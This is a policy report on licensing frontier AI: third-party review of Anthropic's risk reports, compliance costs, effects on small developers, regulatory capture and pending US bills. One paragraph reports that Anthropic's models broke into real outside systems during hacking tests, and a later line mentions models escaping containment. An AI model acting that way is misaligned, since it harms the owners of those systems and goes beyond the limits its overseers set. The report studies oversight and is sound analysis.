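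The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't investigate their doubts using the company's data. Anthropic didn't veto or redact their review, and their conclusions didn't change, but it had the right to do either.

METR got much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July 15, the date the report describes. METR published the review 16 weeks later, on November 5.

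Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A public regulator could face the same problem, but it could at least act on evidence it had to keep secret.

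Review without a veto can still improve a company's research. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey and for counting a missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

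Preparing for a review can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. While collecting records for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

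However, METR can work only with companies that give it access. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, 20 advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). METR's reviews of Anthropic also covered only catastrophic risks. No comparable outsider has had similar access to study whether a company's chatbot makes people lonelier or changes how they vote.

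### What a veto would add

If a regulator had to approve each release, a late system card would delay the release. OpenAI couldn't have decided by itself that GPT-4.1 needed no report, and Google would have had to finish its card before letting the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would probably affect research most at companies that now do little of it. OpenAI and Anthropic already red-team their models for weapons and hacking risks, so a regulator's veto would mainly raise the standard of evidence they had to meet.

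In California, expanding the list of harms the law covers could add more research than giving the state a veto over releases. If the state required a license but kept its definition of a catastrophe, developers might study weapons more thoroughly but still ignore discrimination. Europe's high-risk rules could produce research on hiring bias without a veto, because the tests are cheap and the law will require companies to assess their products. A veto would help prevent weak tests, but only if officials judged the results before approval, which REACH didn't require.

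The Commission can already remove a general-purpose model from the market, but only after finding a problem. Under a license, the developer would have to satisfy officials before release. That would greatly increase the work of a 36-person unit, which might respond by approving models after a superficial check or making developers wait for months.

The most important difference is that a licensing regulator can veto a model. METR, which had no veto, twice agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic could keep using its models whether or not it improved the evidence. A regulator that put the burden of proof on developers could have refused permission until Anthropic did better research, though this would have delayed models that METR thought posed little risk.

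A license that covered only public release would also have missed some of this risk. Anthropic was using one of the most capable models in its August report only internally. To make Anthropic study that model's dangers, a regulator would need authority over training or internal use.

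## What would compliance cost, and would it shut out smaller developers?

A licensed developer would have to pay for tests, and for the staff and documents needed to show a regulator that it ran them. It would also lose sales while its model waited for approval. These costs would deter people from attempting some products, a loss that no company pays for directly. Most published estimates cover only the tests and the paperwork, since those are the easiest to price.

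### Tests and paperwork

The most detailed estimates concern the EU's AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) considered a hypothetical AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that the proposed rules would create and estimated how long each would take. By their estimate, meeting the requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. They expected this figure to fall by about 36% by 2025, because companies would do some of the work anyway and get faster with practice.

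Many companies would also need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, checking and monitoring products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and certify a first product, then €71,400 a year to maintain it.

In the Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), Mueller used these figures to estimate that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and that a small company could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, argued in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had wrongly applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. The original study's totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion,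 a seventh of Mueller's €31 billion.

The €400,000 figure is easier to defend. CEPS thinks Mueller added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance, which is roughly what a company starting from nothing would pay in its first year. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff called it misleading to count the quality system, since most companies making AI already had one. A medical device maker may have one, but a new company of ten people is less likely to.

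Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organizations for *Making digital regulation work* and got cost estimates of a similar size. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of their founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. These were forecasts by companies that would have preferred lighter rules, but they suggest that the original study was not wildly wrong about small companies.

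The best breakdown of compliance costs for frontier models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The organization was arguing for stricter rules, and it based its estimates on the toughest draft then under discussion. It estimated that compliance would cost roughly €820,000 for a model costing about €61 million, and €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment, for one costing almost €2 billion. It assumed that a model trained with ten times as much computing power needs only a third more time for internal testing, so its estimate of compliance costs rises much more slowly than the cost of the model.

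US estimates are thinner. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.*, the policy analyst Will Rinehart examines a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Officials expected up to 15 companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on it, or about 333 hours each. Even at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assume for lawyers, that is about $33,500 per company. Three industry groups said the estimate was far too low, and one executive suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year, though her company handles cryptocurrency payments. The rule required developers to report to the government, so its cost is little guide to what new tests would cost.

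### How much of the money buys research?

None of these studies measured what companies spent, but two give estimates detailed enough to separate testing from administration. In the table, the research share for the EU product study is its budget for training data, robustness and accuracy. For The Future Society's study, it is the pay of the developer's own testers plus the fees of outside evaluators.

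| What the estimate covers | Total | Share for research |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk product, requirements only (Renda and colleagues) | €29,277 | 46% |
| The same product at a 100-person company that also needs a quality system | €294,000–€431,000 | 3–5% |
| General-purpose model costing €61 million (The Future Society) | €820,000 | 38% |
| General-purpose model costing €2 billion (The Future Society) | €1.4 million | 56% |

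The research share looks larger under The Future Society's own categories because three of the five people in its "internal evaluation" team are operations and legal officers. For small companies, the burden is heaviest with the first product, when they pay for an entire management system to support a modest amount of testing. Later products can share that system.

Even the shares of compliance costs that go to research overstate how much research on societal harm a license would add. Developers would do some of this testing anyway, because customers already want AI products to be accurate and robust, and none of it would show, for example, whether a chatbot makes people lonelier.

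Trials with people would cost more, and The Future Society's budget doesn't include any. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues gives a rough idea of the price. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. That time would be worth about €760,000 at the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues use for staff at small companies. A trial with 500 people, large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, would cost about €2.5 million in participants' time, not counting equipment or supervisors. A single trial could therefore cost more than The Future Society's entire budget for the largest models.

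Compliance could cost much more still if an AI license came to resemble medical device approval. The averages Rogers uses, $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device, come from *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, a 2010 survey by Makower, Meer and Denend. Trade associations for device makers and venture capitalists supported the survey, and Makower was a partner in a venture capital firm, although the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the data. Companies with bad experiences of the FDA also had more reason to respond.

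The $24 million is also a broad figure. AuntMinnie's *FDA 510(k) process unpredictable and costly, study indicates* reports that it covers all activities "dependent and/or related" to the FDA, out of a total of $31 million to bring a device from concept to clearance. Some of the $24 million probably paid for tests that doctors would have demanded anyway. The $51 million gap between the two classes is more informative because it includes the cost of clinical trials.

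### Delay and abandoned products

Renda and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for certification is a major cost but don't estimate it. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey in which 58% of EU and UK developers said regulation had delayed a launch. They blamed legal uncertainty for average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year. The survey came from ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, whose members may have had an interest in reporting high numbers. At the top of that range, delay costs a small company about as much as setting up a quality system.

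The wait could also grow if there are too few reviewers. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) warns that Europe may not have enough certification bodies by December 2027, when the rules for stand-alone high-risk products take effect. Any US licensing agency would face the same problem if many developers applied at once.

Abandoned products are harder still to count. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees said they might avoid making regulated AI altogether. The study counts this as a saving, since a company that gives up has nothing to comply with. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly objects that adding up compliance costs leaves out any disproportionate effect on small companies and any benefit from greater consumer trust. Mueller predicted that the Act would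 reduce investment in AI by almost 20%, but the study he worked from measured the cost of following rules, not how companies respond to that cost.

Medical devices provide better evidence because Rogers could observe what happened when the rules changed. Moving devices out of Class III increased the number of first-time companies sevenfold, and moving them from Class II to Class I increased it by 72%. The move from Class II to Class I had no effect on established companies entering those markets. Prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, so patients and insurers had apparently been paying more because of the lack of competition. As with his safety results, this may not hold for a technology as new as AI.

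### A large and a small developer compared

These costs affect companies of different sizes differently. Suppose one developer spends €1 billion on a model and another spends €10 million, and each expects to earn one and a half times what it spent. Both must pay for tests and paperwork, using The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million, and for a 500-person trial at €2.5 million. The regulator then takes 30 days to decide, which is the maximum period of early government access under the June 2026 executive order.

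Each developer plans to replace its model after six months. If the replacement arrives on schedule, a 30-day delay cuts the time the developer has to earn money from the original model by about a sixth.

| | €1 billion model | €10 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit without a license | €500 million | €5 million |
| Tests and paperwork | €1.4 million (0.14% of budget) | €1.4 million (14%) |
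| Trial with 500 people | €2.5 million (0.25%) | €2.5 million (25%) |
| 30-day delay | €250 million (25%) | €2.5 million (25%) |
| Expected profit with a license | €246 million | Loss of €1.4 million |

Delay accounts for almost all of the large developer's costs. Ten such trials would cost it a tenth as much as the 30-day delay, so it should be willing to pay for a great deal of research if that would shorten the review. For the small developer, the tests, paperwork and trial together cost more than the delay. It would be better off not starting the project, and its model would be among the products missing from every estimate.

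The example may overstate the small developer's costs, because a regulator might not demand a large trial for every model. Without the trial, the developer would still make a profit of about €1.1 million. With The Future Society's lower estimate of €820,000 for smaller models, its profit would be €1.7 million.

The estimated cost of delay is probably too high for both. A developer can keep selling its old model while the new one waits, so it loses only the extra money the new model would have earned. If the regulator delays every model by 30 days, each still gets its full six months on the market, and the developer is always a month behind where it would otherwise have been. That matters little if its rivals must wait too, but it could be very expensive if they are in a country that doesn't require a license.

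Waiting for a review hurts a developer more when models are replaced more often. If developers replaced their models every three months and only one of them had to wait 30 days, that developer would lose a third of the time it had to sell each model. A regulator could reduce the damage by starting its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, so that the tests are nearly finished when the model is ready.

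### Do fixed costs protect the largest companies?

Compliance is harder for small developers to afford because much of the cost is the same whatever the size of the company. Renda and colleagues assume that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system is fixed and half grows with the number of staff. By their formula, a company of 100 people without a quality system would pay €264,000 to €401,000 in its first year with one product. A company of ten would pay about €177,000 to €252,000, roughly two-thirds as much.

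Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that such costs would take 40% of the profits of a typical small or medium-sized company, with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin. The 40% figure is about right for the first year, but in later years the €71,400 for maintenance would take about 7% of profits.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that a license is by nature "an act of exclusion," because it legally prevents everyone without one from doing the same thing. His agency oversaw more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. He writes that they created near-monopolies, and that the duties attached to broadcasting licenses, such as promoting a diversity of voices, gradually eroded while the privileges remained. He expects the same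 from a license limited to the most capable AI models.

Radio licenses are an imperfect comparison because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, so a license for one company has to exclude another. But a regulator could license every AI developer that passes its tests. An AI license would protect large companies only if the tests were too expensive for others or the regulator found reasons to turn newcomers away.

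Wheeler's other objection is that licensing would miss too much AI development, because many companies build on open models, which anyone can download and modify. He compares unlicensed AI to the pirate radio stations his agency used to hunt, one of which was a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He also quotes a leaked Google memo whose author thought experimenting with models now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop."

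This objection partly weakens his first one, because the licensed companies don't have a monopoly if free models are good enough for most purposes. But both problems could occur together. A few licensed companies might dominate the most profitable uses of AI, where customers insist on a lawful supplier, while people who ignore the law use modified open models for whatever they like. Honest small companies would do worst, since they couldn't afford the license and wouldn't be willing to operate without it.

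Wheeler still wants AI regulated, by a new federal agency that would set and enforce standards for the effects of all AI systems, large and small. Such standards could also burden small companies, unless the agency kept the cost of proving compliance low.

### Would size thresholds spare small developers?

Supporters of licensing reply that a law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million would be at most about 0.3% of such a developer's yearly sales. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (McGuireWoods, *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also vary its requirements by developer size, and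 its sponsors say it will spare startups (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Europe initially gave smaller companies less relief but has since added more. The original complaint, as TechRound describes it, was that a three-person startup selling a program to screen job applicants faced the same requirements as a company with 10,000 employees. The German AI Association (2026) called the burden on startups and smaller companies disproportionate. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 let companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover use simpler documents and a quality system scaled to their size. ACT welcomed the changes but pointed out that the rules for general-purpose models had not been relaxed.

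Thresholds exempt today's typical startup. *SB 53 FAQs* reports expert estimates that a training run at California's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than most young companies can afford. The Future Society's estimate for a model of the same size is far higher, at €2 billion, mainly because it includes the full price of buying the chips and other hardware. A well-funded startup that rents its computing power could therefore cross the threshold much sooner than the higher figure suggests. It could probably afford the tests and paperwork, which would cost about 2% as much as the training run, but a long delay might still ruin it.

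The harder cases are small developers whose models are as dangerous as those of large ones. Each kind of threshold handles them differently:

| Threshold | Developer with little revenue but a highly capable model | Person who adapts a capable open model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| Computing power | Exempt if it trained the model efficiently | Exempt if only the new training counts |
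| Capability | Covered | Covered if the adapted model is still capable enough |

Only a capability threshold reliably catches these models, but a developer has to test its model to find out whether it is above the threshold, so the exemption can't spare small companies from testing altogether. A regulator could limit the burden by offering a cheap first test and requiring the expensive ones only for models that do well on it. It could also pay for small companies' tests, so that a company's budget wouldn't determine whether its model gets tested.

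For many societal harms, the number of users would be a better threshold than any of these. A chatbot with 2,000 users can't change a country's job market or put much pressure on an election, and a company with 100 million users can usually afford a trial. Marcus's proposal to the Senate and China's rules for AI companions both use this logic. A user threshold doesn't work for weapons, because one user is enough to cause serious harm.

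A licensing requirement could also hurt small companies that are exempt from it. Many build their products on open models that larger developers give away. A developer that earns nothing directly from an open model has little reason to pay for a long review before releasing it, and it can't recall the copies if the regulator later objects. If it kept its next model private, the small companies would have to rent a model from a licensed competitor or continue using an older one.

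A license for particular uses of AI would put more of the cost directly on small companies. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel note that under the EU's rules, a company that puts a general-purpose model to a high-risk use can become responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. There may be thousands of such companies, compared with only a handful that train frontier models. If the regulator had examined the underlying model and let the companies using it reuse the results, they would only have to test what they had changed.

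## Would a licensing agency serve the public?

Licensing will lead developers to study societal harms only if the licensing agency asks for good evidence and bases its decisions on it. Developers might persuade the agency to ask for less, and politicians might make it decide on other grounds. Either would be regulatory capture, in which an agency serves a private or political interest instead of the public's.

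### How an agency can come to serve an industry

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, and companies will work hard for that protection because each has a lot to gain. The cost falls on millions of customers, who each lose too little to organize. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that his article did much to discredit the idea that regulation exists only to correct market failures. But an essay in ProMarket points out that he overstated his case by writing that industries acquire regulation "as a rule."

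The fixed costs of compliance fit Stigler's theory, since they could protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. But an agency can also come to favor an industry that never asked for protection. Officials need to know how frontier models work to regulate them, and developers know the most about that. The agency also needs people who can run the tests, and many people with those skills work for developers or would like to. Even an honest official could gradually adopt the developers' view of which harms are worth studying.

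Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Daniel Carpenter, who also wrote the papers with Ezell and Ting, and David Moss of Harvard Business School observe that people often blame capture when regulation disappoints them (Carpenter and Moss 2013). They want critics to show that the agency abandoned the public interest at the industry's request, not just that companies got their way. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares, came closest in the early 1970s.

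Carpenter suggests in ProMarket testing for capture by comparing what an agency does with what the law tells it to do. A license law that listed the harms developers must study would therefore make capture easier to detect. If the law required research on persuasion, an agency that never asked for any would obviously be failing, but if the law mentioned only "safety," the agency could claim to have done its job.

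Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it could be, from strong capture, which makes it worse than no regulation. In the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of doing serious harm, society expects to gain 20 without a license, and 69 with a license whose test catches 90% of harmful models without delay. If developers persuade the agency to use a test that catches only 30%, the expected gain falls to 33. This is weak capture, because the license is still better than none. If the agency also causes a delay that reduces the gain by 15, to 18, society would be better off with no license, which is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture, which affects most regulation.

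### How developers could shape the research

An outsider might hardly notice that capture had weakened the research. Suppose an agency wants to know whether a chatbot makes its users emotionally dependent. The developer's experts might recommend giving users a questionnaire after one week, and the chatbot could pass because dependence takes longer to develop. An agency with no experts of its own might adopt that test for the whole industry.

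Or the agency might let each developer design its own trial, and a developer could leave out lonely people, who may be most at risk. If the agency then kept the results confidential to protect trade secrets, no outside psychologist could point out who was missing.

AI companies already seem to influence which harms officials think about. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. In 15 of them, experts described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering officials toward some problems and away from others. One expert complained that companies treat demographic diversity in the text and pictures their models generate as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. A developer can measure that diversity at little expense before release, but the measurement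 doesn't show how the model would affect jobs or inequality.

Thirteen interviews covered lobbying and other direct contact with officials. Ten covered influence on academics, who often need companies' computing power and may do research that suits the companies. Nine covered control of information, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

The interviewees also described people moving between government and industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. An official who hopes to move into industry has a reason not to annoy developers, but banning these moves would make it harder for an agency to hire experts.

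Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy. Unlike Stigler, most worried mainly about weak rules or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One economist thought regulatory barriers to competitors were irrelevant when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

Wei and colleagues conducted their interviews in early 2024, before the US government had held back any model, and none of the people they interviewed worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Their study is therefore better evidence about how companies seek influence than about how a licensing agency would respond.

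*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that companies can capture an agency through public comments alone by overwhelming it with information. But a licensing agency would rely mostly on developers' own test results, and it might receive many of them in private.

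The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports 249 cases that fit patterns of capture in 100 news stories about AI policy. One of the main themes was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, such stories mostly show attempts at influence and don't establish that officials gave up the public interest in response.

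### Lobbying and Anthropic's draft bill

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in those months, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

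Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

Licensing would make influence over the agency more valuable. In the earlier example, a developer spends €1 billion on a model and loses €250 million from a 30-day delay, or about €8 million a day. This estimate is probably too high, but even at a tenth of that cost, persuading the agency to approve a model ten days sooner would be worth about €8 million, more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on lobbying in three months.

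These totals don't show what the companies asked for, and POGO notes that some of them favor more oversight. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers is more informative. Politico published it on October 16, 2026, and many safety advocates attacked it.

Anthropic's draft AI bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models for catastrophic risks. But *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price.

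To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who criticized Anthropic's safety framework, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

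If Congress passed the draft unchanged, developers would have little reason to look for unfamiliar harms. The department would need evidence of danger to win in court, and the developer would control much of that evidence. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the EPA in a similar position.

Hashim also finds improvements over the main House bill, including better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

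Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious government, which is understandable after the ban on Fable 5. The draft gives some support to a remark by Wei and colleagues that many companies that favor AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. But it isn't evidence of capture, since it is only a proposal.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the applicant to do the testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it authorize a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking for it. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this checking, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

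This arrangement has advantages. Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and air travel became much safer during the decades in which the agency delegated work to manufacturers. But Boeing paid these engineers and decided on their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change.

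Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS malfunctioned, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee that investigated the crashes found in 2020 that some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the 2012 test but had not told the agency.

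Boeing had therefore done some of the right research and found a warning sign. The system failed because the FAA didn't hear about the result and accepted an assumption the result contradicted. An AI license could fail the same way if developers ran the tests and the regulator read only their summaries.

Congress reformed aircraft certification in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more information about safety-critical systems like MCAS. The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the review of critical design features. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, assigns its own safety advisers to them, and can fine a manufacturer for interfering with their work. Congress kept delegation because the FAA still lacked the staff to replace it.

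The reform seems to have reduced the pressure on these employees without removing it. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit, leaving fewer opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

AI regulators are similarly tempted to rely on applicants. After the ban on Fable 5, Anthropic promised technical help to government testers. That help could make the tests much better, but the testers would need enough expertise to notice if it led them away from a problem.

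### When politicians control approval

In 2026 the more pressing accusation was that politicians were misusing the approval process. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this the inverse of regulatory capture because the regulator becomes the threat.

The government banned Fable 5, delayed GPT-5.6 and kept its review framework secret. The Center for American Progress then said that, without the public finding out, a president could now give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested.

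These examples are hypothetical, and the center accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But it doesn't give the administration the benefit of the doubt, partly because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court and politically since February.

The Cato Institute argues that the risk of retaliation is especially high with AI because models can produce speech that officials dislike. It considers the informal process worse in some ways than a formal license. A license applicant can usually demand reasons for a decision and appeal it, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

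Political control would also reduce research. A developer that expects approval whatever its evidence shows has no more reason to test than one that needs no license, and a developer that expects refusal regardless would waste money by testing. Both would do better to spend the money on winning the government's favor.

The government's own testers have also become less independent. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from CAISI, now called CAISSI, would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

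The center has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research on how safely models perform.

Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working more closely with the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it. ABC News gives no example of the White House changing a finding, but outsiders can't check whether it has done so while the center publishes nothing.

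### Would the agency know what to ask for?

An agency could resist this pressure and still demand the wrong research. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubt that the government could easily hire and keep enough experts to set criteria, review applications and revoke licenses.

They also doubt that the experts would have good criteria. Tests before sale work best when they imitate real use, as a crash test imitates a common accident. Even crash tests may have missed dangers to women, because the dummies represented male bodies. No test could imitate all the uses of a general-purpose model, and the agency would also have to decide which updates require a new license.

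Guha and colleagues warn that a rule may not match the harm it is supposed to prevent. Their example is licensing language models to stop biological weapons. If a would-be attacker can find similar information on Wikipedia, controls on laboratory materials might do more good. They were considering models from 2023, which were much weaker than today's, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that the objection still had some merit in mid-2025.

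An agency's aims can conflict too. To test for discrimination, a developer may need data on people's race or sex that privacy rules discourage it from collecting. Mathematicians have proved that an algorithm generally can't satisfy certain definitions of fairness at the same time. An agency told to make AI fair, private, accurate and safe would have to decide which aims matter most, and developers could lobby for the ones they already meet.

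Guha and colleagues therefore advise against creating a single AI super-agency. They would start by giving the government better information, for instance by requiring reports of harmful incidents. Existing agencies also have useful experience, as the FDA does with AI medical devices. But these agencies might overlook harms that don't belong to any one industry, such as emotional dependence on a general chatbot.

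### What could keep the agency honest?

Published criteria would make it harder for companies and politicians to improperly influence a decision. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to frontier models, so that people can check whether a partner qualifies. That would make it harder to favor one political party.

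Publishing test plans would also help. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their tests and disclose the data and measures they use, much as drug companies register clinical trials. This would make it harder to hide a bad result, but only if officials enforced the rule. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation that found almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials broke the federal reporting requirements, while officials avoided penalizing violators. An AI agency could refuse to consider an application until the developer had reported every registered test.

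Outside assessors could catch the agency's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centers for this role. The centers it proposes are independent of AI developers, but they work under contract for the Defense Department, so they might not stand up to a president who wanted a particular answer. Officials would also still make the final decision.

Assessors whom developers choose and pay have an incentive to be lenient. An agency could avoid this by assigning the assessor itself and billing the developer.

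Courts offer more protection against political abuse. The Center for American Progress wants courts to review any order restricting a model, and perhaps Congress to have the power to override such orders. A judge could then ask why the government banned Fable 5 but cleared GPT-5.6. The effect on research would depend on which side has the burden of proof. If a developer must show that a refusal was unreasonable, the agency can still insist on good evidence. If the agency must prove that the model is dangerous, as in Anthropic's draft, the developer may benefit from not researching the model's harms.

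Courts are less useful when an agency approves a model too easily, because the developer won't complain and the people at risk may not know about the problem or have the right to sue. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, includes a chapter on insurance programs that give consumers a voice in regulation, according to the Tobin Project's page on the book. An AI agency could similarly pay an advocate to argue for people who bear a model's risks without using it. The book also covers review by the executive branch, but that would offer little protection if the president were the source of the pressure.

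All these remedies cost money, but an agency could charge developers for reviews. Ten applications a year at $7 million each would raise $70 million, enough to bring the US testing center's budget up to that of its British counterpart. The agency would have to scale the fee to the developer's size, since a small developer couldn't afford $7 million.

Congress introduced fees for drug applications in 1992, and in return the FDA agreed to meet deadlines. The median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, but about ten months for standard applications in 2018, according to research that Guha and colleagues cite. The researchers think the FDA may have saved some of that time by relying on less evidence. An AI agency could try to avoid this by charging fees without promising a deadline, or by not counting time when a developer still owes it a study.

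## What would the bills before Congress require, and could they be enforced?

Three proposals in Congress would give federal reviewers of AI models clear legal powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The day before, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act in November.

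None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the next one. SAFE AI is now the only proposal with sponsors from both parties. The July version of FRONTIER had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, hasn't formally joined the revision.

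### Approval, inspection or emergency order

MONITOR is a true licensing bill because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer with weak evidence would have to strengthen that evidence or wait.

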